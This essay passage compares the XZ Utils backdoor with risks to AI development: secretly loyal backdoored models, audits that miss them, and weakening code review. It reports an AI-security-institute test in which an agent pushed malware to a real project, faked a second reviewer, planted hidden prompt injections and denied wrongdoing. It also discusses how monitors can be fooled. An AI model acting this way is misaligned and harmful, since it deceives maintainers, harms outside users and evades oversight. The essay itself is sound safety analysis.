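The short list of names is the most useful advantage because it reduces the number of audits needed. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated audits for each combination of a name and an activating situation. With 100 situations, for example, 25 names would require 50,000 audits, which a large company could probably afford, while 2,000 names would require four million. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search too expensive.

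A search could also test the right combination and still miss the loyalty. Given both the name and the situation, Petri elicited the loyalty in three of 20 audits of one diluted model and in none of the audits of the other two. False alarms are also a problem, because the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such audits before Lamerton and Roger had trained it to be loyal to anyone.

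A reader of Banerjee's essay raised a more basic objection, that "loyalty" is hard to define for a program that lacks a person's continuity. Lamerton and Roger largely answer this by defining loyalty as a measurable rise in outputs that favour someone, which occurs only under the activating condition. Their definition does not require the program to feel loyal.

The earlier LessWrong essay on secret loyalties is also somewhat optimistic. It suggests that auditors could pretend to be the person a model serves and see how it responds. But it points out that an attacker, unlike an accident of training, can study a company's audits and keep adjusting the model until it passes. This is a serious objection when the attacker is an insider, and a good reason to keep audit details from the people who train the models. Banerjee's comparison may well be right, but being easier to stop than misalignment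 is a low standard. Banerjee is also not confident that companies have the monitoring and logs the argument relies on.

### How many people would have to look

Freund was one of a great many people using test versions of Linux, which made it more likely that someone would find the backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that each observer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance, *p*, of tracing an anomaly to its cause. The chance that at least one of *n* observers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 99 per cent for 50,000 observers and about 5 per cent for 500, perhaps the number of people at a company who closely observe a training run.

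An engineer who can inspect the training data and earlier copies of the model is much more likely to notice tampering than a typical user. If 500 observers each had a 1 in 100 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 99 per cent. A small group can therefore make up for its size if its members have the skill, access and time to follow up odd results.

Colleagues are also not independent observers, because they use the same tests and hear the same explanations. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a trusted colleague gives everyone an innocent explanation for the anomaly and they all accept it, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many people are looking. Jia Tan similarly offered an innocent explanation for the Valgrind errors.

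Some observers have no chance of noticing tampering because they see nothing unusual. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off on the platforms where contractors rate its models. They were off for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations were involved. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logs that should have revealed the problem, and the contractors had little reason to wonder why the system had not blocked something. This was an accident, and a later search found no harmful misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other problems it did not know about were now more likely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon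 filters off*.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, mentions a widely used model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions. People noticed because the behaviour was visible in normal use, whereas ordinary users would see no sign of a well-made backdoor.

AI models can add many more observers, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that it should have included. Staff came across that group in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found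 a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

An outside evaluator's involvement led to the discovery of an incident that the company's own search had missed. Outsiders who see only the finished model would be less likely to prompt such a discovery. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because some problems arise long before the final version. Evaluators with that access could compare early copies of a model and ask where its data came from, and an infiltrator would have had less time to win their trust.

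## July 2026: an AI agent uses false reviewers to push malicious code

In one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, found the clearest case so far of an AI agent using some of Jia Tan's methods. The test, run between 25 and 28 July 2026, was a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated company network. Some of the agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

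AISI disclosed this on 4 August in *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only to invited customers for cybersecurity work, took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### A bug fix with malware inside

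The most serious run, by a Mythos 5 agent, lasted 34.5 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found a public repository whose name happened to match one. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the test system. Neither developer was connected with AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, because it wrongly assumed that a machine in the exercise would install it as an automatic update.

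It then sent the project a pull request containing a working bug fix and hidden malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have reached anyone working on the code and later anyone who downloaded the released program. The agent also wrote to the maintainers under invented names. In a discussion on the project's page, it left instructions, invisible to human readers, that told other people's AI coding assistants to run its code, a technique called prompt injection.

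A GitHub user who was not part of the exercise recognised the malicious instructions. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that the user ran the code in an isolated container and then publicly warned the maintainer. The agent briefly controlled the container but did not escape it or obtain any passwords.

The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier posts and presented the malware as an accident. It also used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog a summary of the agent's reasoning, which included a plan to wait a few minutes so that the comment would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for verifying the code. The maintainer concluded that the pull request contained malware and closed it.

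AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the exercise within about an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in July in which their models broke into real systems during tests, but The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that neither involved deceiving people.

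### How much the test conditions explain

AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the prompt also barred the agent from the machine it was supposed to enter first, so there seemed to be no permitted way to finish.

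Willison thought that under these conditions attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". The open connection explains how an agent could reach a real project, but not why the agent invented a reviewer. AISI also points out that in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

The 17-to-two split is also a poor guide to which model is more dangerous, because most of the actions belonged to a few connected sequences. Counting runs is fairer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Even this comparison is uncertain, since AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

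At first, AISI could not say whether the agent had recognised its targets as real people. In one passage of reasoning, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but then still treated the two developers as part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, tested this by recreating the run in a simulation. The researchers stopped the simulation just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They then made up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After that, they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation directly.

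After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that real people would be harmed.

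The results suggest that ignorance is not the full explanation, because better evidence changed the model's answers much more than its actions. But the experiment was a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. They also suspect that Opus 5.5, the only model that did not attack, held back partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test of its conduct.

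Newer models do not reliably behave better. Anthropic recreated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI. In the recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later Anthropic models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

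AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The agent and Jia Tan

Both attacks joined useful work to false endorsement, but they differed in nearly everything that takes time.

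| | XZ Utils | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28 months from first patch to backdoored release | One run of 34.5 hours |
| Useful work | Hundreds of commits, plus reviews and releases | One bug fix |
| False support | Apparent sock puppets who asked for a new maintainer | A second account that vouched for the code |
| Authority | Could change the code and publish releases alone | None |
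| Discovery | 34 days after release | Before the maintainer accepted the change |

The false support also came at different stages. The people who pressed Collin in 2022 never had to vouch for any code, while the agent's second account had to defend a specific change that someone had just called malware. That account had no history to give its opinion weight.

Jia Tan also had to explain away a symptom of his malicious code, the Valgrind errors. Fedora's developers accepted his explanation, whereas the maintainer in July rejected the agent's. This fits the view that the XZ attack worked mainly because of Jia Tan's record. The comparison is imperfect because a bystander had already run the agent's malware, which was also easier to recognise than a payload split between test files and a release tarball.

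The incident is good evidence that current models can carry out several parts of an XZ-style attack, including researching maintainers, writing a plausible fix, inventing supporters and making up a cover story, without a person directing each step. It is weak evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for a cyberattack.

### Whether AI makes patience cheap

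To build a long record for an agent, an attacker would need it to produce helpful patches for months or years. AI has already made such patches quick to produce. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl packages describes making that many changes with AI help, along with 58 releases. Boehs counted 276 commits under Jia Tan's main email address in more than two years. The Perl maintainer reviewed every change and had to repair some that broke things, so the AI was not working unattended.

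An unattended agent has also tried to build a reputation. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* reports that in February 2026 an account called "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of its creation. Maintainers of several well-known projects merged some of them. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* adds that the account did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it did disclose this in an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, and cited its merged work as a qualification. The agent seems to have been looking for paid work, but an attacker could use a similar record to ask for commit access.

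With an AI agent, the useful part of an operation might cost about a sixteenth as much as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at one software company each spent an average of $856 on the coding tool Claude Code in April 2026 and opened about 44 pull requests, or about $19 per pull request. Three hours of skilled work, the guess used above for one of Jia Tan's commits, costs about $300 at $200,000 a year. The $19 leaves out the time developers spent directing and checking the tool, so an agent working alone might cost more.

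With the resources needed to run one Jia Tan, an attacker could then run about 16 helpful identities in different projects. If each had an independent 1 in 20 chance of becoming a maintainer, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent.

The identities would not be independent. Accounts run by the same model may share writing and coding habits, and discovering one could expose the rest. In AISI's exercise, one agent left an account's credentials in a public place, and agents in other runs found them and used the account. GitHub later suspended the account, so none of them could use it.

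AI also cannot shorten the time an infiltrator must wait for access. Collin gave Jia Tan commit access after 14 months, and sending patches faster might have looked odd without getting that access any sooner. The agent in AISI's most serious run worked for less than a day and a half, and no public case shows an agent keeping up a false identity for years.

It nevertheless seems more likely than not that someone will try this within the next few years, since an attempt takes few resources and an attacker can abandon a fake identity that fails. No known attack has followed this pattern. If someone does try it, a long record of good patches will become weaker evidence of good faith, which will also hurt honest newcomers. AI companies would be exposed mainly through the open-source libraries they use.

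### Review when AI writes most of the code

AI agents already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an insider's change is now one of far more changes than colleagues can read closely.

The best measurements come from an ordinary business-software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

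| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the load probably rose more in lines of code than in pull requests.

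Jia Tan made eight malicious commits. If each of eight changes had an independent 21 per cent chance of drawing a written comment from a person, the chance that none did would be about 15 per cent. At the earlier rate of 39 per cent, it would be about 2 per cent. Most comments concern something harmless, so the chance that all eight would get past the reviewers is higher in both cases.

More encouragingly, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. For changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review AI-written code as other code, and they wrote slightly more comments on it. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects. The measures are especially poor at detecting sabotage, because developers seldom reverse a change that causes no visible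 trouble. The company was also unusually keen on AI and does not train leading models, so practice at an AI developer could be better or worse.

There is little evidence on how well reviewers catch deliberate flaws. In the test on 11 sabotaged codebases described earlier, neither the best AI auditor nor people with AI help found the flaws reliably. Anthropic later checked whether its AI monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which its models attacked real systems. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

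Human reviewers can also be fooled by a good explanation, as Wielaard admitted about Jia Tan's misleading commit. It would help if reviewers, human or AI, judged what a change does before reading the author's explanation.

AI reviewers could help because they do not tire or run out of time. One could compare every release tarball with its repository and flag any build script that reads a test file. These checks might well have exposed the XZ trigger. A company could run checks this thorough on every change to its training code.

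But an attacker with access to the model behind an AI reviewer can practise getting past it, as they can with data screens and audits. Nobody could have practised on Collin in this way. Using several different models as reviewers would make practice harder. AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they may read instructions that people never see.

Human review is therefore most useful where a hidden change would do the most harm. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. An AI company could require a person to read any change to its data filters, the code that scores a model's answers or the release system. The staff who write that code should not decide which changes need human review, because Jia Tan was able to remove ifunc from the features that Google's service tested.
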